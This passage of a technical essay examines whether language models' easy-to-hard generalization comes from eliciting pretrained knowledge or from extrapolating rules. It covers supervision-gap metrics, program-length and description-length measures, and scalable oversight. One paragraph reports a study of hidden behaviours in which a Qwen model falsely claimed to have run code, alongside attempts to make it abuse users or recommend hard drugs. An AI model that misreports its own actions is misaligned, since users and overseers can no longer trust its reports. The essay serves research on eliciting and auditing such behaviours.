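# Elicitation versus extrapolation as explanations of easy-to-hard generalization

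## The finding and its two explanations

Easy-to-hard generalization is a language model's performance on hard problems when it has been given correct answers only to easy ones. It is often surprisingly high. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave a language model ten third-grade science questions with answers, then tested it on college questions in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences. It did almost as well as it did with ten college examples. For Llama-2-70b, the model they studied most, high-school examples worked about as well as college ones.

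The first explanation, elicitation, is that the model already has the knowledge or skill that the hard problems need, and the easy answers only get it to use what it has. If so, the difficulty of the examples should matter little. The second explanation, extrapolation, is that the model learns a rule from the easy cases and applies it to cases outside their range. Success then depends on whether the model has learned the right rule or another rule that fits the easy cases equally well.

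### Models and labels

A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. The pretraining text contains plenty of chemistry and algebra, but also wrong answers, jokes and lists of unanswered exam questions, and a base model can continue a question in any of these styles. Labels, meaning correct answers attached to questions, narrow down which style the model uses.

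There are several ways to supply the examples. In-context learning puts a few worked examples into the prompt, the text the model receives as input, without changing the network. Fine-tuning continues the training and changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. QLoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less memory; it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict answers from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a question. Below, "training" covers all of these methods, including in-context learning. A model that gets a question with no examples is working zero-shot.

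People want to train on easy problems because hard ones are difficult to label correctly. *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase et al., 2024) gives medicine and law as fields where labels are expensive and even experts' answers are noisy. It also cites specialised physics problems with objective answers that people who hold or are studying for doctorates can get wrong as much as 40% of the time.

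Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, illustrates how bad the labels can get. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review the whole set, with language models as a cross-check. They passed 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143, though some repairs changed only the worked solution. For the other 689, they could not establish whether the question and answer were sound. Current models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the items where the question or the answer itself had been corrected, so many of the models' apparent mistakes had been mistakes in the benchmark. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a separate study from September 2026, reports that a close review of 99 of the physics questions found 16 reference answers to be incorrect or physically impossible.

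The general difficulty is called scalable oversight, a term from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would be trained on the user's verdict after a few hours of inspecting the result, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. The robot therefore has to learn from signals that are quicker to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible, which reflect the user's wishes imperfectly. Training on easy problems is a different compromise, because the labels are correct but belong to problems other than the ones that matter.

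*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with this compromise for AI systems that carry out safety research. Some of that research consists of judgements that human reviewers systematically get wrong. One option is to train the systems on related tasks that people can grade, and to rely on the skill carrying over. But nobody can measure whether it has carried over without grading the hard task, which people cannot do. Bowkis and colleagues identify two possible solutions, one of which is to understand generalization well enough to predict it. It therefore matters which explanation is correct, because a good score on college exams is evidence about ungradable problems only if whatever produced the score is also at work there.

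### The experiments

Hase and colleagues simulated a lack of answers to hard questions by using questions whose answers are known. They sorted these by difficulty and compared models that had seen answers only to easy questions with models that had seen answers to hard ones, grading both on hard questions.

The questions came from four public datasets. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from American schools, here from grades 3 to 8. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam, and the study used only its high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions whose answers require combining several facts. GSM8k is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems without answer choices.

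They used seven measures of difficulty, because no single one is obviously right. Six reflect human notions:

- school grade level
- an expert's rating from 1 to 3
- the kind of thinking required, on an educators' scale that runs from remembering to evaluating
- the length of the question in words
- the length of the answer in characters
- the number of reasoning steps in the solution

The seventh, minimum description length, is based on the probability that several smaller models assign to the correct answer, averaged over training sets of increasing size. It stands in for a situation where a weak judge finds a problem hard and a stronger model has to solve it. No dataset had annotations for all seven.

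Accuracy fell as difficulty rose on almost every measure, so the measures capture something real, but they correlate weakly with one another. Hase gave one reason in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Teachers need both easy and hard questions within a single grade's exam to rank pupils, so the expert difficulty rating is close to independent of grade level by design. Problems also vary along many dimensions, and a question about obscure facts may take hardly any reasoning.

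The easy and hard sets excluded problems of medium difficulty where the data allowed it. On ARC, grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and grade 8 as hard. On GSM8k, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven. MMLU had only two levels, high school and college.

Most of the results concern Llama-2-70b, a base model from 2023 with 70 billion parameters (weights) that is far weaker than today's leading models. Hase and colleagues also ran parts of the study on its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions and on two other open models, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-72B. The third-grade result at the start of this section comes from Mixtral. Prompts held ten examples, or eight for StrategyQA and GSM8k, whose examples usually included written-out reasoning. Probes and QLoRA used 160 labelled questions, which for QLoRA meant about a dozen weight updates. The study used so few examples because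 a fair comparison needs equal numbers of easy and hard training questions, with enough hard ones left over for the test, and the MMLU selection has only 603 college questions.

For each answer choice, the researchers ran the question and that choice through the model and recorded a vector of activations *z* at the last position. The probe is a single vector of weights *w*, and it predicts the choice with the highest score *w*·*z*. The probe can therefore use only what is already present in the activations of an unchanged model, which matters a lot for choosing between the two explanations.

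### The supervision gap recovered

To express how good easy labels are, Hase and colleagues compare them with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the zero-shot model. The ceiling is the same model with labels on hard problems. The supervision gap recovered, or SGR, is the share of the distance between them that easy labels cover:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three quantities are accuracies on hard test questions, and they differ only in which labels the model was given. An SGR of 100% means that easy labels helped as much as hard ones, and an SGR of 0% means that they gave no improvement over having no labels.

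Suppose a model answers 50% of the hard questions correctly with no labels, 60% with hard labels and 58% with easy labels. Hard labels add 10 points and easy labels add 8, so the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. Now suppose a second model answers 59% correctly with no labels, 60% with hard labels and 58.5% with easy labels. Hard labels raise its accuracy by one point and easy labels lower it by half a point, so the SGR is −0.5/1, or −50%. The second model's SGR is 130 percentage points lower, even though its accuracy with easy labels is only 1.5 points below its accuracy with hard labels, compared with 2 points for the first model.

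The SGR is unstable when hard labels add little accuracy, because that gain is its denominator. A one-point error in the easy-label accuracy moves the SGR by 10 percentage points when hard labels add 10 points, and by 100 when they add one. A test too small to rule out that hard labels add nothing is also too small to put useful bounds on the ratio. One-point errors are routine at these sample sizes. An accuracy near 50% on 603 questions has a standard error of about two points, not counting variation from the choice of prompt examples.

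The ratio also doesn't measure absolute accuracy. A model whose accuracy rises from 20% to 25% with either kind of label has an SGR of 100% but still gets three-quarters of the questions wrong.

With this in mind, here are the estimates for Llama-2-70b with in-context learning, on hard questions only, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Dataset | Difficulty measure | SGR | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
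| ARC | Grade level | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 1,588 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 0.98 ± 0.36 | 1,588 |
| ARC | Kind of thinking | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 1,588 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 603 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 | 427 |
| GSM8k | Reasoning steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 333 |

These results are the basis for the headline figure, a recovery of 70 to 100%. The ARC rows support it well. The other three support it less well, since their intervals all include a recovery of one half, and the StrategyQA interval extends below zero. Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but for MMLU and StrategyQA the p-value against an SGR of zero is 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The intervals are narrower when the test covers questions of all difficulties (1.00 ± 0.27 for MMLU, 0.87 ± 0.32 for StrategyQA, 0.98 ± 0.39 for GSM8k), but including easy questions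 makes the test less demanding.

Prompting Llama-2-70b with examples drawn at random from the full range of difficulty, and testing it on the same range, raised its accuracy from 86% to 92% on ARC, from 48% to 57% on MMLU, from 62% to 73% on StrategyQA and from 5% to 56% on GSM8k. On ARC, where the SGR is most precise, labels of any kind add only about six points, so most of the ability was there zero-shot. Labels matter most on GSM8k, where easy labels also look weaker. With QLoRA, recovery stayed within 70 to 100% on the other three datasets but appeared to be worse on hard GSM8k problems. Hase told Filan that the gap does seem to grow on tasks with longer chains of reasoning.

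Otherwise the pattern was fairly stable. On MMLU, the SGR was near 100% for Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, although it began to fall when the training questions were far easier than the test questions. The SGR varied somewhat with the training method but stayed high for in-context learning and QLoRA, which Hase and colleagues call the two most effective methods.

Easy labels can be the better choice when hard labels cost more or contain more errors. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, which roughly matches the ratio of high school to college questions in MMLU (1,143 to 603). On the same budget, probes trained on easy questions beat those trained on hard questions more often than not when tested on hard questions. They also corrupted the labels, with twice the error rate on the hard ones. On MMLU, easy labels gave the better probe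 once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Later results are mixed. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues ranked questions by how well thousands of models had done on them. They found only limited generalization, which weakened as the difficulty gap widened. By contrast, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy instances alone improved results on harder ones for every method tried except plain supervised fine-tuning.

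### Why elicitation looked likely

Hase and colleagues favour elicitation. They hypothesise that easy data brings out latent knowledge, which a model has but does not show in its default answers, in much the same way as harder data does. They explicitly do not conclude that the training taught the models entirely new skills. The small quantity of data supports this view. Ten high-school questions contain almost no college chemistry, so a model that answers college chemistry questions after reading them must have learned the chemistry elsewhere, and pretraining is the obvious source.

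In the interview, Hase suggested that the examples both get the model to answer truthfully and indicate what the task is, for instance biology at the level expected of a college student. Trivial questions, such as what colour the sky is, produced only part of the benefit.

However, the experiments did not test this hypothesis against extrapolation. Elicitation would produce a high SGR, but so would learning a general rule from easy cases. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not check whether the test questions had been in the models' pretraining text, so some of the correct answers may have been memorised. Recalling memorised answers would be a kind of elicitation, but it would be weak evidence of how well models handle problems whose answers nobody has written down.

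Filan asked Hase how to interpret the results if the models succeed because they could already do the hard tasks. One could conclude that the experiments are unrepresentative, since the worrying cases are those where the model lacks that ability. Or one could take it as good news, because models can do more than they show and need only a nudge. Hase replied that these are different use cases. The results are promising for steering a system that is clearly competent. But when a task is truly novel, with no reason to think that the training data covered it, the situation looks more like older research on compositional generalization, the ability to solve new problems by combining known parts, where results were much worse.

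Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained recurrent networks, an older type of neural network, from scratch to translate simple commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. When the test commands were a random sample, the best network got 99.8% right. When the networks were trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and tested on sequences of 24 to 48, the best result was 20.8%, even though every word in the test commands had appeared in training. In another experiment, the training commands included "jump" only by itself but other verbs in all sorts of combinations. On new commands that combined "jump" with familiar words, the best network scored 1.2%. The score on the same test with "turn left" was 90.3%, apparently because the turning action had already occurred inside many other commands.

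Hase and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own findings to pretraining. Lake and Baroni's networks learned only from the training commands, whereas Llama-2 had already learned a great deal in pretraining. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because pretrained models have failed in the same way. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with factors of up to four digits. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Neither training it on written-out intermediate steps nor training it for much longer fixed this.

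Pretraining, then, does not guarantee success beyond the training range. It seems to matter whether pretraining supplied the particular skill. It had only partly done so for multiplication, since even GPT-4, a stronger model, got just 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right without fine-tuning. If there was little skill to elicit, the model had to extrapolate from the examples, and 1.8 million were not enough. College biology, by contrast, is covered at length in textbooks and lecture notes. The comparison fits elicitation better than a general ability to extrapolate in the models of that period, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

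The two sets of results also use different measures. Lake and Baroni, and Dziri and colleagues, report plain accuracy, while the SGR is relative to what hard labels achieve. Hase and colleagues note that this makes their findings compatible with the earlier failures. Their models also did worse on problems with more reasoning steps, but this happened whichever labels they had, so the ratio cancels out most of the drop.

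## What it means to elicit knowledge

Elicitation means prompting or lightly training a model so that it uses knowledge or skill it already has. The phrase "already has" makes this definition hard to test. When a model answers college chemistry questions after reading ten easy ones, a defender of elicitation can always say that the model must have known the chemistry beforehand, and cite the answers as proof. If every success counts as proof, no experiment could show that a gain came from anything else.

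One approach is to count information. Any method of improving a model gives it new information, in the form of a prompt, labels or changed weights. This information is measured in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose a few thousand bits take a model from failing a task to doing it well, but describing how to do the task from scratch would take many millions. Then most of the information the model uses must already have been in its weights.

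On this basis, a prompt or a period of training elicits a skill if it raises the model's score to a stated level while supplying far less information than the skill contains. A claim of elicitation is false if the model reaches that score only after taking in about as much information as the skill contains, because that is teaching. It is also false if a second model that lacks the skill reaches the same score with the same small amount of information, because that amount was then enough to teach the skill. The claim has to include the score because a model may need only a short prompt to reach 70% but much more information to reach 95%.

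### The shortest program that does the task

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures this information as the length of a computer program. The paper starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, mostly brings out that knowledge. The hypothesis is closely related to elicitation and is just as vague about what a model "has".

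A task T, in their definition, consists of a set of inputs, how often each one occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches δ on average. A second quantity lets the program use a trained model's weights without counting them:

C(T) = min { length(P) : score of P ≥ δ }

C(T | model) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to the model ≥ δ }

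Subtracting C(T | model) from C(T) gives the information the model contains about the task. Elicitation corresponds to a large C(T) and a small C(T | model). Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task when C(T | model) is at most b bits. They see no principled way to decide how small b must be for adaptation to count as superficial, so they plot score against program length.

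No algorithm can compute these shortest lengths in general. But any program that works gives an upper bound, so the researchers searched for short ones. Their programs are Python scripts, and the length includes any data and weights in the script but not the standard software libraries. Some scripts contain a compressed prompt. Others contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them when run, or contain an adapter, a small set of already trained weights to add to the model. The model itself compresses the text, so passages it predicts well take up little space.

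They tested this with three open models (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B) on GSM8k, English-to-French translation and an instruction-following test. Programs of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), about the size of one image in the ImageNet dataset, were enough for strong scores on some of these tasks.

Much smaller programs produced most of the improvement. Without adaptation, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8k. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%, a gain of at least 42 points. A program the size of the ImageNet picture, about 150,000 bytes larger, added six more points to reach 78.4%, and the largest programs did hardly any better.

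The researchers also ran the tests on networks with random weights. A random Olmo3 7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8k with any of the programs, whereas the pretrained one reached 67.6%. The definition calls for this kind of control, and the result shows that the programs did not supply the skill by themselves. The control is lenient, though, because a random network hasn't learned English either. A model trained on everything except mathematics would make a fairer comparison.

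Reaching a base model's best score took much more information. Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits for GSM8k and 25 million for following instructions. SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8k score only with a program of 50 billion bits, around 6.2 gigabytes. SmolLM3's three billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a program of that length could hold an entirely different model. A much shorter program may exist, but until someone finds one, this result is not evidence of elicitation.

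Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8k from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the post-trained models' performance very little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance reachable and post-training makes it reachable with a short program. They also note that post-training for both models included the training data for GSM8k and for the instruction-following test. The models may therefore have learned part of the skill during post-training.

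The other half of the comparison, C(T), is harder to estimate because it requires finding the shortest program that works without any model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not try to estimate it. It is safe to assume that C(T) is very large for college biology, but it is tiny for some other tasks. For example, Python multiplies whole numbers exactly with a single symbol, so a short program that multiplies correctly is not evidence that the model contributed anything.

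### What training adds to a model

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the labels and ask how much of their information ends up in the model. If a model gives the correct label a probability p, the label costs −log₂ p bits: one bit at a probability of 1/2, two bits at 1/4, and almost nothing if the model was nearly certain. Adding up these costs during the first pass through the training data, with each label scored before the model trains on it, gives the description length of the labels, or MDL. The excess description length, or EDL, is what remains after subtracting what the same number of fresh labels would cost the finished model:

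EDL = MDL − n × L(test)

Here n is the number of training labels and L(test) is the trained model's average cost per label on new questions.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the untrained model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice has the questions and the labels, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the model's predictions, so that labels the model rates as more probable take fewer bits. They both train on that label, which keeps their copies identical, and then she sends the next one. At the end Bob has Alice's trained model, although she never sent him any weights. The length of her whole message is the MDL, and the EDL is the part of it that the model learned in a form that helps with new questions.

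Suppose Alice sends 100 four-option labels in 120 bits, and encoding each fresh label with the trained model takes 0.9 bits. A hundred fresh labels would take 90 bits, so the EDL is 30 bits. If the labels were random, each would take two bits to send, and each fresh label would still take two bits after training. The EDL would then be zero, even if the model had memorised every label Alice sent.

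Eliciting and teaching should affect this measure differently. When a model already has the skill, most of the improvement comes from the first few labels, so the EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows, and the total is small relative to the improvement. When the skill is new, the EDL per example can rise at first. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of K separate concepts, in which each example covers one concept. Early on, the labels are surprising, but so are the answers to fresh test questions, since most of them involve concepts the model hasn't met. Little of the information therefore counts as absorbed. The EDL per example peaks at around 1.8 times K examples, then declines as more examples cover concepts the model has already seen.

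They report that models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families behave this way on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most telling experiment, the researchers first taught a model multiplication in one notation, then measured how much information it needed for a related task. The amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. This intervention is better evidence than a comparison between different tasks, because the researchers knew what they had taught the model. *Bits That Count* (2026), which measures EDL, reports that when a model already has a skill, a few bits in a single example are often enough for it to reach a large share of its best performance.

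EDL has limits as a test. It depends on the training procedure, since a badly chosen learning rate makes the early labels take more bits to encode than necessary. It also measures how much the predictions improved, not how the model makes them, so memorised facts, a general rule and a shortcut that happens to work can all give the same number.

Easy-to-hard experiments deliberately violate the theory's assumption that training and test questions come from the same distribution. Suppose that 100 easy labels take 60 bits to encode, and that the trained model then needs 0.3 bits for a fresh easy label and 1.2 for a hard one. The EDL is 60 − (100 × 0.3) = 30 bits when measured on easy questions, but 60 − (100 × 1.2) = −60 bits when measured on hard ones. In the theory, a negative value is a sign that training damaged the model's predictions, but here it only reflects that hard labels are harder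 to predict. One could instead measure the EDL on easy questions and compare it with the gain in accuracy on hard ones. Little information absorbed and a large gain would fit elicitation, but would also fit the model learning a simple rule that happens to be correct.

Task complexity avoids this problem because only the score on the target task matters. If a prompt of ten easy examples gets a model to do well on hard questions, that prompt is a short program for the hard task.

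A cruder way to limit the information is to limit the number of weights that training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, and a short seed can specify which ones were chosen because the choice was random. So in favourable cases, half the benefit of full fine-tuning can fit into about 200 bytes, though training might use those bytes to teach the model how to lay out its answers.

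In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) added controls to this kind of test and studied behaviours instead of knowledge. An earlier search had found prompts that made one Qwen model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour while updating only 5% of an adapter's parameters. This produced 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter for the false claims about code, and none of it for the other two behaviours. The contrast appeared only at intermediate settings, because the model learned nothing with too few parameters and could learn any of the behaviours with all of them.

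### How much information ten labels carry

The answer to a question with four options carries at most two bits, so ten answers carry at most 20 bits, which can distinguish between 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities. Pretraining might leave a model with a million different ways of continuing an exam question, including those of a good student, a weak student and a joker, and ten labels could in principle select one of them. But they could not teach the model college physics, because specifying even one physical constant to seven digits takes about 23 bits.

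This is the strongest argument for elicitation in the multiple-choice experiments, but the questions in a prompt carry information as well as the labels. If each question runs to 60 words with its options, and a word takes about five bits to encode, ten questions come to 3,000 bits. This rough estimate is of the same order as the size of the 545-byte program that helped Olmo3 32B so much. The questions show the subject, level and style of the exam. But they still amount to less than half a kilobyte, and when they come from a third-grade science test, very little of that information is relevant to college physics.

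Fine-tuning and probing supply more information. Hase and colleagues used 160 labelled questions for these methods, which carry at most 320 bits in their four-option labels and, at the same rate as before, about six kilobytes of question text. The worked solutions in the GSM8k examples can also demonstrate a procedure, which a single-letter answer cannot, so the argument from how little information the examples carry is much weaker there. It is also weaker when experimenters choose examples for their effect. Trying 1,000 prompts and keeping the best adds up to ten bits that are not counted in the labels. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their examples at random and averaging over five draws.

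Donoway and colleagues argue that one label can provide far more information than its own entropy, meaning the average number of bits needed to encode it. If that were right, a limit of 20 bits for ten labels would be too low. They consider a learner choosing between m equally likely hypotheses, each of which assigns one of k possible labels to a question. Their proposition sets two conditions:

- exactly one hypothesis agrees with the label that the learner sees
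- the hypotheses are spread evenly over the labels, so that each label has m/k hypotheses behind it

The proposition then implies that specifying the label takes log k bits but removes log m bits of uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct. With two labels and a thousand hypotheses, a one-bit label would remove about ten bits of uncertainty.

However, the two conditions together rule out such a case. The first implies that one hypothesis corresponds to the observed label, and the second implies that m/k hypotheses do, so m = k and the two amounts are equal. Donoway and colleagues mention in their proof that the amounts coincide when m = k, but they treat this as a special case, although their conditions permit no other.

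Without the second condition, a single label can exclude many hypotheses. If one of 1,024 hypotheses about a yes-or-no question predicts yes and the rest predict no, a yes identifies the right hypothesis and provides ten bits. But the answer is yes only once in 1,024 times. A no excludes one hypothesis and provides about 0.0014 bits. The average is 0.011 bits, which equals the entropy of the label. In general, the information that a label provides about the correct hypothesis cannot, on average, exceed the label's entropy. Donoway and colleagues mistakenly write that it can reach log m even when the label's entropy is small.

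So the limit of 20 bits holds on average across prompts, though a particular prompt can exceed it by chance. The mistake does little harm to their wider argument, because elicitation requires a short list of candidates, and this doesn't depend on a label conveying more information than its entropy. In their example, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One worked example is enough to show which kind of reply is wanted, and the model can already do the sum.

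### Answer format, truthfulness and subject

Some of the benefit of examples may have nothing to do with knowledge. A base model that has the right answer can still be marked wrong because it writes the answer in the wrong form or goes on to invent another question. A few examples at any level of difficulty will fix that. If examples did nothing else, easy and hard ones would work equally well, the supervision gap recovered (SGR) would be close to 100%, and the result would be very weak evidence about what the model knows of hard material.

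Format can also distort the information measures. Models learn it quickly, so the EDL per example may fall early in training. This looks like elicitation, even if the model still has to learn the skill from scratch. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

Hase and colleagues tested the format explanation with trivial questions. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions in the layout of MMLU and 40 yes-or-no questions in the layout of StrategyQA, all easy enough for a small child. Two examples are what people use to wash dishes and whether the sky is green when it's sunny. They put these questions in prompts of the usual length, without written-out reasoning, and tested Llama-2-70b and Mixtral on the hard questions.

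Accuracy on the hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, and in three of four comparisons the best prompt was significantly better than the others. If only the format mattered, every prompt would have worked equally well. The pattern was inconsistent, however, and on StrategyQA, Llama-2-70b gained nothing from hard examples. The case against the format explanation also relies on difficulty making a difference, which is in some tension with the hypothesis that easy data elicits knowledge in a way that hardly depends on difficulty.

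Hase told Filan that the trivial prompts account for "somewhere around half" of the effect of easy supervision, but that the measurement is noisy. He attributes that share to truthfulness, perhaps through activations that track truth in any subject, and the rest to the cue about what the task is.

The control cannot confirm the part about truthfulness, because the trivial questions have both the right layout and correct answers. Separating the two would take trivial questions with wrong or random answers. This limitation matters less for the choice between elicitation and extrapolation, because a question about washing dishes contains no biology and no rule for working out biology. Any gain it produces in a model's college biology score therefore does not come from teaching a rule that carries over. If Hase's estimate is right, about half of the benefit is of this kind. The other half could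 come from eliciting knowledge of the subject or from learning something new about it.

How much of the benefit from examples comes from layout alone depends on how answers are scored. On the multiple-choice tests, Hase and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options, so it wasn't penalized if it would otherwise have written something else. On GSM8k, the model had to write a complete solution. Examples helped by far the most there, but the trivial-prompt control covered only MMLU and StrategyQA, so these results don't show how much of the GSM8k gain comes from laying out a solution properly.

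### Facts that a model has stored but cannot retrieve

The definition assumes that a model either has some knowledge or lacks it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, constructed an intermediate case. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained language models from scratch on only these biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Since the models had already been trained on everyone's biography, fine-tuning only needed to teach them how to answer questions from those biographies.

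The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text up to a fact, they predicted the first piece of that fact correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet they could answer almost no questions about the second half of the people. Accuracy hardly changed with larger models, more than a thousand passes through the biographies, or many fine-tuning settings. The models did somewhat better on birth dates, which always came directly after the person's name, and answered 33% of those questions correctly.

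Average accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6% when the text included five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved accuracy for others who had just one.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person's name. With five shuffled biographies per person, a probe could identify the employer almost every time before the text stated any facts.

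By the definition, light training failed to elicit these facts even though they were in the weights, so a failure to elicit a fact does not prove that the model lacks it. The result also depends on which methods count. A program could have the model recite a whole biography from the person's name, then copy out the employer. This would probably work, because each sentence makes the next one predictable, and the program is short, so C(T | model) would be small. A claim about elicitation should therefore specify what the model may do before it answers.

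These findings suggest that elicitation should work well in easy-to-hard generalization for college science, which thousands of textbooks and web pages explain in different words. It should work much less well for a fact that appears once in an obscure paper, even if the question is easy to understand.

### Answers that a model can derive but has never stored

The product of 3,847 and 6,212 probably appears in no training text, so a model that gets it right is unlikely to be recalling the answer. If the model has anything to elicit, it is the skill of multiplying. Task complexity can be applied to such a skill because a task is defined by a whole range of inputs rather than a list of answers. If a short prompt makes a model multiply correctly across the range, and a similar model without the skill fails with the same prompt, the prompt has elicited the skill. Hase leans towards this view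 of his own results, suspecting that models trained on many biology textbooks learn core principles of the subject as well as individual facts.

Composition, where a model has the parts of a skill but has never put them together, is a less clear case. Suppose a model can carry out 20 operations, and a new kind of problem needs five of them in a particular order. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences, so specifying the right one takes about 22 bits, slightly more than the 20 bits that ten four-option labels can carry. We therefore can't tell by counting bits whether the labels selected a skill that was already complete or showed the model how to assemble one, since both need very little information. Both also depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

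Ten labels are too few to teach a model college biology because the subject covers so much. But they may be enough to specify a short rule, such as a simple rule in arithmetic, so success at a skill that follows such a rule could be elicitation or extrapolation.

Enough information does not guarantee that a model will learn the rule, either. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems, which contained vastly more information than a description of long multiplication, and the model still failed on larger numbers. So while we can rule out teaching when the training data contains too little information, we can't conclude that teaching took place just because the data contains a lot.

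### Skills that appear only after long training

Some skills emerge only after a great deal of further training, but the training may not have taught them. Its length is a poor guide to how much information the model needed, because training is a search, and a long search can end in a small change. For example, someone might fine-tune a model for weeks and then find that adjusting 100 parameters has the same effect. By the definition, that would still be elicitation, because those 100 values hold at most 1,600 bits. Researchers can also start from the base model and sample its answers many times to see whether some are already correct.

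If nobody finds a small change that works, the skill may still have been within reach, because every measurement of C(T | model) is an upper bound. SmolLM3's 6.2-gigabyte program is the result of one particular search, and a better search might find a smaller one. One short program is enough to establish that a skill was within reach, provided that the skill is complex and a control model fails. To establish that it was out of reach, researchers would have to rule out every short program. The closest they can come is to create the gap themselves, as Donoway and colleagues did with multiplication, and compare the same model before and after they fill it.

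## What it means to extrapolate, and what theory says about it

To extrapolate is to apply a rule learned from training cases to cases outside their range. A model that has learned addition from two-digit numbers extrapolates when it adds two ten-digit numbers. Prediction inside the range is interpolation, even if the case is new. The same model interpolates when it adds 47 and 38, as long as its training included similar sums.

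*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation error as a model's average loss on inputs outside the support of the training distribution. The support is the set of inputs that the distribution can produce, and the loss measures how far a prediction is from the truth.

Whether an input counts as outside the training data depends on how we describe it. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) points out that with many features, most test points lie outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the data. By that standard, answering nearly any exam question would be extrapolation, because its exact mix of words is new. The definition is useful only when we describe inputs by a few features, such as the number of digits in a sum.

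Extrapolation also differs from handling a new mix of familiar cases. Suppose 90% of the training problems are easy and 10% are hard, but the test has equal numbers of each. This is covariate shift, where the mix of questions changes but the correct answer to each question does not. Weighting each hard training problem by 5 (0.5/0.1) and each easy one by 5/9 (0.5/0.9) makes the training mix match the test. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, calls this problem sample bias correction and likewise assumes that the answers follow the same rule in both sets. Reweighting needs training examples of every kind of problem in the test. If the training set has no hard problems, the weight for a hard problem is 0.5/0, and there are no hard examples to apply it to. Easy-to-hard experiments deliberately leave out the labels for hard problems, so reweighting can't explain their results.

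### The domain adaptation bound

The best-known theorem about training on one distribution and testing on another comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns yes-or-no questions and a learner that picks a predictor *h* from a fixed set H. With easy problems as the source of training data and hard ones as the target, it reads:

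error of *h* on hard ≤ error of *h* on easy + ½*d* + λ

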